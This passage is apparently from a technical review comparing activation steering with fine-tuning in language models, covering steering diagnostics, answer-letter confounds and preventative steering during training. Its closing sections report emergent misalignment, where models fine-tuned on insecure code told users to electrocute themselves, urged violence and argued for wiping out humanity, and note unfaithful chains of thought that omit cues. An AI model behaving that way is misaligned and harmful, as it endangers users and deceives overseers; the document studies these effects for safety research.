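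Such a shift can make a model overlook information in its prompt. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seeking power and gave it school word problems. In one, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the task was to find the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it could not solve the problem without the cost of the pizza. It wrongly reported missing information in 11 of 100 problems, and its accuracy fell from 75 to 53 per cent.

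To prevent this, they ran the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples and found which tokens received most of the attention in each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. They then computed the main directions in which the keys of those tokens differ from the keys of the rest. If the columns of U are these directions, key-orthogonal steering replaces r with

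r − UUᵀr,

which no longer shifts attention along them. They applied this correction only to the fifth of the heads where steering posed the greatest risk. On the word problems, the false complaints fell to 1 in 100 and accuracy recovered to 70 per cent, while the replies were almost as power-seeking as before.

The table compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The TruthfulQA columns show the effect of steering or training for truthfulness, and the last two columns give accuracy on unrelated questions, averaged over four target behaviours.

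| Method | TruthfulQA, free text | TruthfulQA, two options | Science questions (ARC) | Word problems (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 72.0 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 75.0 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary query steering | 66.1 | 84.4 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| Key-orthogonal steering | 65.9 | 84.2 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

LoRA's performance on unrelated tasks got worse as the training set grew. The difference in truthfulness was smaller on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, where two-option accuracy was 83.5 per cent without intervention, 83.9 with LoRA and 86.4 with key-orthogonal steering.

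Steering had a data advantage in this comparison. The 4,000 ordinary examples included 1,000 from GSM8K, one of the tests of unrelated ability, while LoRA trained without any such material. A developer could have mixed the same examples into LoRA's training data to protect those abilities. But overlap with the tests does not explain all of the improvement. When Luo and colleagues used only reading-comprehension examples for the correction, average accuracy on four ability tests was 42.7 per cent, compared with 26.6 per cent for ordinary query steering and 55.5 per cent with the full mixture.

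The researchers trained and tested truthfulness on the same collection of questions, so LoRA's lower score does not measure out-of-distribution generalisation. In a separate experiment, they steered the model to put its reply in quotation marks and lengthened the prompt from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. Compliance fell from 88.5 to 36.4 per cent with ordinary query steering, but only from 84.6 to 71.6 per cent with the key-orthogonal version. They did not test a fine-tuned model in that experiment.

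Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, used small training sets too, but turned the steering vector into a change of weights. For each attention head and each MLP neuron, they take the matrix W that writes to the residual stream and the steering vector v for that layer. They then change W by

ΔW = λ v̂k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is v rescaled to length one and k̂ is Wᵀv rescaled in the same way. The edit makes the component write more or less along v, mainly for inputs where it already did so. The size of λ depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for an average input:

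λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The settings ρ and α control how large and how selective the edits are. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.3 gets λ of about −0.33, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit.

On Llama 2 7B Chat, the procedure raised the average refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak attack from 49.9 to 88.2 per cent. Average accuracy on mathematics, programming and commonsense questions fell from 35.5 to 28.0 per cent. The procedure needs no gradient descent, but it produces an ordinary model with altered weights.

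Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned models for refusal, truthfulness and shorter reasoning, using only the examples of the desired behaviour from the data behind their steering vectors. Full fine-tuning and ordinary steering produced similar trade-offs between the target behaviour and other abilities. Full fine-tuning for refusal often made models, especially Mistral 7B, reject harmless questions too. LoRA with rank 1 barely changed the models' behaviour, but it is a weak baseline, and this result is better evidence about rank 1 with a small training set than about LoRA in general.

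### A comparison with thousands of examples

*CorrSteer* compares steering with fine-tuning in Gemma 2 2B, using a larger training set. In each layer, the researchers added the sparse autoencoder direction whose activity correlated most strongly with correct answers, at a strength equal to its average activity on correctly answered questions. They used 4,000 questions for MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, and 1,000 for GSM8K.

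The table shows accuracy and the side-effect ratio, which is the share of changed answers that went from right to wrong.

| Test | Unmodified accuracy | Steered accuracy | Fine-tuned accuracy | Side-effect ratio, steered | Side-effect ratio, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.2 | 55.5 | 55.8 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 30.4 | 30.9 | 35.3 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GSM8K | 54.4 | 40.3 | 47.0 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

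On MMLU, the two methods reached nearly the same accuracy. Steering corrected about 700 wrong answers and made about 180 correct ones wrong, while fine-tuning corrected about 1,600 and made about 1,100 wrong. Someone who needs a model to keep its existing correct answers would prefer steering here. On MMLU-Pro, fine-tuning was over four percentage points more accurate, and the side-effect ratios were almost equal.

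Both methods made the model worse at GSM8K. The steered model's score had a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. A variant that dropped unhelpful directions was safer, scoring 53.1 per cent with a side-effect ratio of 0.59, but did not improve on the unmodified model.

The ratio covers only changes on the task for which the researchers steered or fine-tuned the model, so it excludes the damage to unrelated abilities that Yang and colleagues included in their measure of side effects.

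The researchers also tested steering directions on tasks other than the ones they were chosen on. Directions chosen on MMLU raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 14.0 to 19.7 per cent, while directions chosen on MMLU-Pro raised it to only 17.6 per cent. In these tests the model could write anything. When it was restricted to the answer letters, it scored 30.3 per cent without steering, and MMLU-Pro's own directions added less than a percentage point. Much of what transferred may therefore have been the habit of answering with a letter. Transfer also failed in some cases. Directions chosen on one set of questions about social bias lowered the MMLU-Pro score from 14.0 to 11.0 per cent. The researchers did not include a fine-tuned model in this test.

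### Sorting the results by data and shift

The table lists the comparisons that included fine-tuning, from the smallest training sets to the largest.

| Comparison | Examples per target | Change in the inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Small sets | Not measured separately | Full fine-tuning close to steering, rank-1 LoRA weak |
| Luo and colleagues | Small sets of several sizes | None | Key-orthogonal steering ahead of LoRA |
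| Yang and colleagues, small subsets | 24 | None | Difference in means ahead of LoRA on one of two models, behind full fine-tuning on both |
| *AxBench* | 144 | New instructions, same language | Prompting and fine-tuning ahead of the difference in means |
| Yang and colleagues, language test | 144 | Four other languages | LoRA ahead of the difference in means on both models, A-PSR ahead of LoRA |
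| *CorrSteer* | 1,000 to 4,000 | None | Equal on MMLU, fine-tuning ahead on the other two tests |

Only the language test measures how much of an effect remains after a stated shift. Sun and colleagues' jailbreak prompts may well have differed from their training examples, but a refusal rate under attack does not show how much of the original effect was lost. Tests of mathematics or general knowledge also use inputs unlike the training data, but in those tests the intervention is meant to have no effect.

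In the language test, difference-in-means steering gained less than LoRA and full fine-tuning on both models. Results were mixed for Llama 2, where the answer format changed, and for Sinii and colleagues, who transferred trained vectors and fine-tuned models between two sets of mathematics problems. The results that favour steering over LoRA on small training sets, including the earlier ones for contextual linear activation steering, are evidence of sample efficiency rather than out-of-distribution generalisation, because the test inputs resembled the training data.

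A change of language is also only one kind of distribution shift. The language test mostly uses concepts that the model is told to mention, and an instruction to mention apple trees means the same in Italian as in English. None of these comparisons removed an incidental feature, such as an answer letter, that had accompanied the target in training. If the argument for steering is correct, its advantage should be largest in that case.

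The models in the table are small, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. The effect of size is hard to predict from their results. In *AxBench*, prompting improved from 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the difference in means stayed at 0.24, so prompting may be even harder to beat on a large current model. In the language test, however, retention for the difference in means rose from 0.46 on the smaller model to 0.88 on the larger one.

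## When a steering vector picks up incidental features

Steering can still overfit to incidental features of its training data. Balancing the contrast pairs reduces this problem but does not reliably remove it. Developers can detect the overfitting, mostly with tests that reuse a vector they already have.

### Steerability as a slope

The broadest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, who in 2024 built difference-in-means vectors for 40 datasets. Each dataset covered one behaviour or trait, such as sycophancy, an interest in science or a willingness to be given new goals. They used 40 per cent of the questions to build the vector, 10 per cent to choose settings and 50 per cent for testing. They ran the experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Every question had two lettered options, which in many datasets were "Yes" and "No".

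For each question they computed the logit difference,

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻),

which is the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the other answer, before the softmax. They averaged m over the test questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line through the seven averages by least squares. The slope of that line is the steerability. It is positive if the vector works as intended, zero if it does nothing, and negative if it has the opposite effect.

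With only three strengths, −1, 0 and 1, the slope is half the difference between the values of m at the two ends. Here is an invented dataset of four questions:

| Question | Letter of the target answer | m at −1 | m at 0 | m at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 4 | A | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1 |

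The dataset's overall steerability is 1, which looks good, but on half the questions steering shifts the model away from the target behaviour. The slopes average 2.5 when the target is (B) and −0.5 when it is (A). If the effects of behaviour and letter add up, the behaviour contributes 1, the midpoint of the two slopes, and the letter contributes 1.5 in favour of (B), so the letter has a larger effect than the behaviour.

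### Wrong-way inputs and answer letters

Tan and colleagues found that every behaviour they tested had some inputs with negative slopes, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In several datasets, this was true of almost half the inputs. In some datasets, including the one on preferring small immediate rewards, the slopes formed two clusters, so the average slope represented neither. When they repeated the layer search for the worst datasets, they got the same layer as before, so a badly chosen layer is an unlikely cause.

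Part of the variation in steerability between inputs came from the answer format. The researchers had randomised the answer letters, and "Yes" and "No" where they applied, so that each stood for the target equally often. Even so, the model was easier to steer towards some letters and words than others. Steering worked better towards (B) in a dataset about accepting a new, neutral goal, and towards (A) in one about a model's awareness of being a language model. "Yes" was generally easier than "No". These features explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

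Language models also tend to favour certain letters without any steering, but that is a separate bias. A constant preference for (A) shifts m by the same amount at every steering strength and does not change the slope, so the usual corrections for it do not help here.

Balancing can fail because the letter's contribution cancels only if it is equally large when (A) is the target and when (B) is. Suppose the letter coordinate of the difference is +2 when (A) is the target and −3 when (B) is. Over a balanced dataset it averages −0.5, so the vector pushes every answer slightly towards (B). Alternatively, the vector may contain no letter component, and later layers may respond to it more strongly on some questions. The 2024 experiments do not distinguish these explanations.

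### Relative steerability under changed prompts

Tan and colleagues tested transfer by adding a sentence that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." They put it either in the system prompt, which holds the model's standing instructions, or at the start of the user's message. They built some vectors with the ordinary prompt and others with an encouraging or discouraging system prompt, then tested each vector with a different prompt from the one used to build it.

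Their measure of transfer from prompt A to prompt B is relative steerability,

s_rel = s(v_A, D_B) / s(v_B, D_B),

where s(v_A, D_B) is the steerability on questions with prompt B of a vector built with prompt A. They rescaled the vectors to a common length so that a longer one would not look better. Suppose a vector has a steerability of 1.2 with its own prompt and 0.6 with the new one, where a vector built for the new prompt reaches 0.8. Retention, the measure used for transfer across languages, is 0.6/1.2, or 50 per cent. Relative steerability is 0.6/0.8, or 75 per cent. The gap between the two arises because the new prompt makes the model harder to steer with any vector.

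Vectors that worked well with the original prompt usually worked with the changed prompts too. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompt and with the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, although the average effect was smaller with the changed prompts, especially for Qwen. Steerability was also correlated between the two models (0.77 with the original prompt), so it seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

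Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both prompts. The relationship was weak (the correlations between relative steerability and the difference in behaviour were −0.26 and −0.46), but it is inconvenient because developers often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

All these tests used lettered options. None included a fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether fine-tuned models depend more on incidental features than steering vectors do.

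### Following the letter or the meaning

More recent work suggests that newer models still have this problem. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for it in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used NormBank, a dataset about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. When building the vectors, they always labelled taboo as (A), normal as (B) and expected as (C). They then froze each vector and changed the lettering of the test questions.

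If (A) now means expected and (C) means normal, a vector for "expected" should raise the score of (A). If the vector has captured the letter instead, it will still raise the score of (C). The table shows how far steering moved the scores by meaning and by letter, averaged over the models and three pairs of labels. A positive number is a move towards the target.

| What (A), (B) and (C) now mean | Move towards the original letter | Move towards the intended meaning |
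|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (unchanged) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

With every new set of labels, the effect depended more on which letter a label had replaced than on what the option meant. When the researchers replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, a vector that had favoured (C) favoured Z or 3, even if they moved that option to another row. A component with 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length kept 96.3 per cent of the letter effect.

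Letter and meaning always went together in the examples, so these vectors were unlikely to separate them. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when the examples aren't balanced. The researchers also steered about three-quarters of the way through each model, later than most developers would, and found that the letter effect appeared mainly in later layers.

Results also differed between tasks. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the effect again followed the letter overall, though not in Qwen. On Social Chemistry 101, which asks whether actions are good or bad, it followed the meaning. But Gao and colleagues steered in middle layers for that dataset, so depth may explain the better result.

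### Warning signs in the activations

Some trouble is visible before any steering takes place. Braun computed two numbers from the recorded activations for 36 of these behaviour datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. One is the agreement among the contrast pairs, which is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The other is how well the two groups separate along the vector. If each activation is reduced to its position along that direction, the separation is

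d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻)),

the distance between the two group means divided by the typical spread within a group.

Steering had larger effects and moved fewer test questions the wrong way in datasets with higher agreement or better separation. Overall, it moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. A quick substitute for agreement is the average length of the individual difference vectors divided by the length of their average. This ratio was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least, because vectors that point in conflicting directions cancel out and make the average short.

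Low agreement or poor separation is a good reason to distrust a vector, but high values don't rule out an incidental feature, because a consistent one makes the differences more alike and the groups easier to separate. In the three-dimensional example with one question about religion and one about taxes, the vector is pure sycophancy when the letters are balanced, with an agreement of 0.64 and a d′ of 4. If (A) is the sycophantic option in both questions, the vector is half sycophancy and half letter, yet the agreement rises to 0.97 and d′ to 8.

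Agreement between activation differences also depends on the prompt template. Braun compared seven templates and found that those with instructions or worked examples made the differences much more consistent. Even so, steering shifted the answers to between 29 and 43 per cent of questions in the wrong direction with every template. Agreement scores are therefore useful for comparing datasets that share a template. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model.

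### Moving vectors to other tasks

Three studies from 2026 moved vectors further from their training data, with mixed results.

In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) built vectors for 36 writing styles, including formal tone, emojis and rhyme. They built the vectors from answers to everyday questions, such as what makes a good cup of coffee, and chose each vector's layer and strength using similar questions. They then applied the vectors while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails.

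Many styles were much weaker in the new tasks, particularly in summaries. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. It is hard to say how much was lost, because one judge model scored the original answers from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. A weaker style also doesn't necessarily mean that the vector had captured something incidental, since a summary of a research abstract has fewer natural places to use "you" than advice about exercise.

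Steering gave a more encouraging result for chain-of-thought faithfulness. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) added cues to multiple-choice questions, each pointing to a wrong option. The cues were a Stanford professor's opinion, a block of metadata, a hint about the grading and an improperly obtained tip. The researchers steered three models towards mentioning the cue in their reasoning.

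Steering worked reliably only on the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. With the professor cue, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the cue by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Where steering worked, the cue or dataset the vector came from made little difference. The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with the effect of a vector built for the test setting (0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with its effect in the setting it was built for (0.11 and 0.22).

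The two high correlations partly reflect shared noise, because the researchers measured both effects on the same questions. When they measured each effect on a separate half of the questions, the correlations fell to 0.41 and 0.75, though halving the data also lowers a correlation. The layer varied between settings too, which may explain some of the differences between datasets. Still, these vectors apparently did not depend much on the details of one cue. They also did not work by making the model follow cues more often. On MMLU, the model chose the suggested answer 32 per cent of the time before steering and 35 per cent after, while the share of those answers that did not mention the cue fell from 31 to 5 per cent.

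*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) reports the clearest failure, in a comparison of steering with fine-tuning. The task was to predict the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network from four whole numbers. A teacher model was fine-tuned on 50,000 examples of the task. A student model, fine-tuned with LoRA on the teacher's writing about unrelated topics, picked up part of the skill through subliminal learning. For comparison, the researchers trained a steering vector directly on the task.

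The table shows R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Test inputs | Steering vector | Fine-tuned student |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers in digits, as in the task examples | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| The same numbers plus one half | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Whole numbers spelled out in English | −0.13 | 0.16 |

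Spelling out the numbers doesn't change the task, so a method that had learned the underlying function should lose little accuracy, but the steering vector lost all of it. A second task, counting how often a letter occurs in a list of words, gave a similar result. On counts up to 10, which the training data covered, accuracy was 27.3 per cent for the unmodified model, 48.8 per cent with the vector and 59.8 per cent for the best student. On counts from 11 to 15, the student got 11.1 per cent right and the steered model got none.

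The student had some advantages over the vector. Its adapter acted throughout the model, whereas the vector changed one layer at the last token of the prompt. For the number task, the student's training text contained no digits, so it had less opportunity to become dependent on them. The teacher did train on digits, and its R² fell from 0.92 to 0.49 when the numbers were spelled out, so it kept more than half. The unmodified model also had almost no ability to do the number task, but the argument for steering applies to concepts a model already has. The result shows that a trained vector can overfit to a format, but not that this happens for every behaviour.

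### Five diagnostic tests

The tests below are ordered from least to most effort. They also apply to fine-tuned models, but the random-label test then requires fine-tuning again on shuffled answers.

The developer can compute the slope for every test question and group the questions by letter, option wording, length and topic. If the inputs that steer the wrong way cluster in one group, the vector probably contains that feature, and the developer should rebalance the pairs on that feature and rebuild the vector. If they do not cluster, the behaviour may have no single direction in the model, and it makes more sense to split the dataset into narrower behaviours or try an edit that varies with the input.

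For free-text replies, counting the changes in each direction also reveals effects that an average can hide. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma 3 12B with the grading cue on GPQA, 15 per cent of answers began to mention the cue and 15 per cent stopped mentioning it. The average change was close to zero, although the vector had altered almost a third of the answers.

A developer can check whether a vector has picked up the answer letters by keeping the vector fixed, swapping the letters on the same questions and measuring again. If the effect stays with the old letter, the developer can rebuild the vector from balanced pairs or from replies without letters, or project the letter direction out of the existing vector. The letter direction is the average activation after the letter A minus the average after B, over questions where the letters are unrelated to the behaviour. In the toy example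 it is (0, 2, 0), and projecting it out of the unbalanced vector (2, 1.6, 0) gives (2, 0, 0). In a real model the letter and behaviour directions may overlap, so removing the first can weaken the second, and the developer needs to test the vector again.

Newer methods try to remove unwanted features from a steering vector without naming them in advance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) compares the target with several other classes and suppresses the variation they share. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a difference-in-means vector into more consistent parts. In one case, a vector for unsafe content contained directions for rejecting requests, and removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

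Many researchers compare their steering vector with random directions of the same length. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that several vectors meant to improve pneumonia diagnosis did no better than 20 random ones. A stricter control is a random-label vector, built by repeating the whole procedure with the labels scrambled. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) explains that random directions test whether any typical push changes the answers, while scrambled labels test whether the fitting procedure alone can produce the effect.

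In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B with two kinds of random vector. They made random-label vectors by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference before averaging, and made the others from random combinations of the eight main directions in the activations. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every vector to disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The real vector had an effect of 4.23.

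| Control | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Controls that beat the real vector, of 320 | Share with cosine similarity above 0.5 to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 | 0% |
| Combinations of the main activation directions | 3.84 | 0 | 7.8% |
| Random-label vectors | 4.12 | 4 | 25.3% |

The real vector beat all but four of the random-label vectors, but this did not meet the researchers' strict significance threshold. All four had a cosine similarity above 0.80 to the real vector, so they pointed in much the same direction. This happens because randomly flipping the signs of the pairs rarely cancels out what they have in common. With 128 pairs, 70 might keep their sign and 58 lose it, which leaves about 9 per cent of the common part. Averaging also shrinks the parts that differ between pairs, so the common part can still make up a large share of the vector after rescaling.

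Luo, Liang and Xuan therefore recommend publishing the cosine similarities along with the comparison. Flipping exactly half the pairs in each small block, as they did in later tests, should also cancel more of the common part. If random-label vectors point in a different direction from the real one but have a similar effect, the effect is probably a general disturbance. Using more pairs, a different layer or a lower strength may help. If not, the developer should drop the vector. A vector can pass this test and still have picked up the answer letter, because if (A) is always the sycophantic option, scrambling the labels removes the letter and the sycophancy together.

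To test whether a steering vector depends on its prompt template, a developer can keep the layer and strength fixed and change the template, for example by rewording the instructions, writing digits as words, or removing the options and asking for a free-text reply. The developer then builds a second vector in the new template for comparison. If the second vector works in the new template and the original does not, relative steerability is low and the original depends on its template. The remedy is to build the vector from several templates and hold one back for testing. If both vectors fail, the new setting is hard to steer in general, and the developer may need another strength or another method.

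The most revealing held-out task for testing a steering vector is one that uses the same answers as the original task but that the model already does well. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, studied Llama 3.2 1B on simple logic questions. The model always answered that the second statement followed from the first, even when the first was "Alice is married to Bob" and the second was "Alice is married to Alice". They built a vector from the model's successes and failures and added it late in the model. When they applied it only to the types of question the model had been getting wrong, accuracy rose to 100 per cent.

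The steering vector reduced accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent on types of question the model had already mastered. It pushed every answer towards "contradiction" rather than repairing the model's logic, and adding a bonus to that label's score had the same effect. Tests of unrelated knowledge, such as trivia questions, would not have revealed this because they do not use the label.

The examples caused the problem because the model could succeed on a contradiction only by writing "contradiction", which made success and label almost the same thing. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels among the successes and failures, swapping the labels in the templates, or removing the directions that feed directly into the label scores. Steering in early layers was weak and unspecific in their tests, so applying the same vector in an earlier layer is unlikely to be enough. After any of these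 repairs, the developer should retest the model on the task it had already mastered before trusting an improvement on the original task.

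## Controlling how fine-tuning generalises

Steering mostly draws on what a model can already do, so developers usually have to fine-tune a model to teach it new facts or a new skill. Fine-tuning can generalise too much, so that the model learns the task but also acquires an unwanted trait. Developers can limit this by steering the model during training or by changing the training examples.

### Emergent misalignment

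In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had security flaws. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that when people then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who needed money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

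In the usual test, a model answers eight open-ended questions and a second language model judges the answers. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sampled 100 answers to each question and had the judge score them from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. They discarded answers that scored below 30 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 50 for alignment. Domingues and colleagues follow Betley and colleagues in using a stricter rule, which counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. An answer that scores 40 for alignment and 60 for coherence is misaligned under the first rule but not the second, so misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare.

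Researchers have since produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad medical advice and on examples of cheating on harmless tasks, and also with rank-1 LoRA adapters. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues produced it with answers that only express unusual tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

Chen and Arditi (2025) point out in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* that a model can fit the insecure code either by learning narrowly to write flawed code or by learning broadly to be the kind of assistant that deceives its users. Researchers still disagree about why training so often produces the broad solution. Some attribute this to fine-tuning strengthening a misaligned persona that the model already represents, along a few directions that steering can also act on. Others attribute it to the intent that the data imply, or to properties of the training process.

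A single overall rate also does not show what kind of misbehaviour a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a benchmark with 3,202 test items for eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They excluded items on the same subject as the training data and compared most models with a control fine-tuned on the same prompts but with harmless answers. Across eight models and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways.

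### Preventative steering

Developers usually steer against an unwanted trait by subtracting its vector after training. Preventative steering, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed in *Persona Vectors* (2025), adds the vector during training instead. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

1. Collect answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite, by giving a model suitable instructions and having a judge filter the results.
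2. Compute the difference in means between the two sets, using the activations at all the answer tokens. This is the persona vector, v.
3. Fine-tune on the task data. Throughout training, add εv to the residual stream at one layer and every token, where ε is the strength, while gradient descent updates the weights as usual.
4. Remove the vector, and use the fine-tuned model without it.

Joint adaptation, described earlier, also combines a weight change with an activation edit, but it keeps both.

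A model with a single weight shows why adding the unwanted trait helps. Suppose the training answers have a trait level of 1, and the model's trait level equals its weight w, which starts at 0. Adding the vector changes the model's level to w + ε, and training reduces the loss (1 − w − ε)².

| Strength ε | Loss at the start | Trait level after training, vector removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
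| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −2 |

Without the vector, the weight has to supply the whole trait. At a strength of 1, the vector supplies all of it, so the gradient is zero and the weight does not change. At a strength of 3, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the weight down. Once the developer removes the vector, the model shows less of the trait than before training.

Grant and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training data that displays an "evil" persona. At the start of ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient pushed activations towards the persona vector, but it pushed them away when the vector was added at a strength of 2. The loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75 and was higher at 2 than without steering, yet the protection kept improving as the strength rose. The method can therefore work without making the training answers easier to predict.

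They also altered the gradient directly, without adding a vector. When they forced its component along the persona vector to point away from the trait, the model's score for evil after training was 0.5 out of 100 instead of 90.0. Deleting the component left the score at 89.6, so the model can acquire the trait through other directions. When they deleted the component while using preventative steering, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so the push along this direction explains only part of the protection.

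### Steering during training or afterwards

Fine-tuning on the most extreme answers gave the model an average score of 91.7 for evil. Preventative steering reduced this to 33.3 at a strength of 2 and to 2.8 at a strength of 9. Steering with a random vector of the same length made almost no difference.

Preventative steering can also block things the model should learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the training answers in capital letters, to represent something harmless the model should learn from the same data. After ordinary fine-tuning, 99.4 per cent of the model's text was in capitals, compared with only 50.8 per cent with preventative steering at a strength of 2. Stronger steering that almost eliminated the evil persona also kept the model from learning to write in capitals. The benefit also varied between traits, and the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0.

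Chen and Arditi compared steering during training with steering only afterwards, in a case where the developer wants the model to learn most of what is in the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after its training cutoff, each rewritten as 20 question-answer pairs. They expected this to increase hallucination, because new facts and invented ones are both outside what the model has already learned, so training on the new facts could make it more likely to state either kind. They then adjusted each method until hallucination returned to its original level.

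| Method | Strength | Accuracy on the new facts | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without steering | 0 | 93% | Reference level |
| Subtracting the vector after training | 2.0 | 37% | Substantially lower |
| Adding the vector during training | 1.25 | 79% | Preserved |

The original model answered about 6 per cent of the questions correctly, so preventative steering kept most of the new knowledge, while steering after fine-tuning lost most of it. The comparison matches the two methods' effects on hallucination, but it covers only one model and one trait, and the steering acted on all layers.

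Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical data that had not caused unwanted traits. The steering reduced sycophancy and hallucination from their ordinary levels to about zero, with a negligible effect on MMLU. It therefore seems that a developer who is unsure whether a dataset is harmful can use the method with little loss of the model's general knowledge.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that induce sycophancy or hallucination, while applying preventative steering at a single layer. Within each series of strengths, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 percentage points and coherence held up, though MMLU does not measure every side effect. Without steering, scores for both sycophancy and hallucination were between 89 and 100 out of 100. Even at the highest strength, sycophancy scores were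 still between 28 and 76, and hallucination scores between 70 and 95. Steering at only one layer may partly explain why suppression was weaker than in Chen and Arditi's experiment.

Preventative steering also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Steering against hallucination made them refuse considerably more often, perhaps partly by offsetting damage that the hallucination data had done. Steering against sycophancy had small effects, and the safety tests gave conflicting results on whether it had made the models safer. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, but their results are a good reason to include several safety tests alongside MMLU.

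### Vectors taken from fine-tuned models

Preventative steering keeps an unwanted trait out of the weights. Researchers can also go the other way, fine-tuning a model and then extracting what it learned as a vector. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, did this with the insecure-code data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, without answers, and computed

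v = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ (h′ᵢₜ − hᵢₜ),

where hᵢₜ and h′ᵢₜ are the two models' activations at token t of prompt i, nᵢ is the number of tokens in that prompt, and N is the number of prompts. Averaging within each prompt first gives long and short prompts equal weight. They then added the vectors to the original model and tested it on two sets of harmful requests, counting an answer only if it was both harmful and coherent. As a control, they repeated the procedure with secure code. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B, which gave no such answers before fine-tuning or steering.

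| Training data | Fine-tuned model, two tests | Original model with the vectors, two tests |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 19.8%, 28.7% | 23.3%, 35.3% |
| Secure code | 9.9%, 15.0% | 0%, 0% |

The vectors from insecure code reproduced the broad misbehaviour, although nobody had built them for that purpose. They also produced it at a higher rate than fine-tuning did in all five other models. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-27B.

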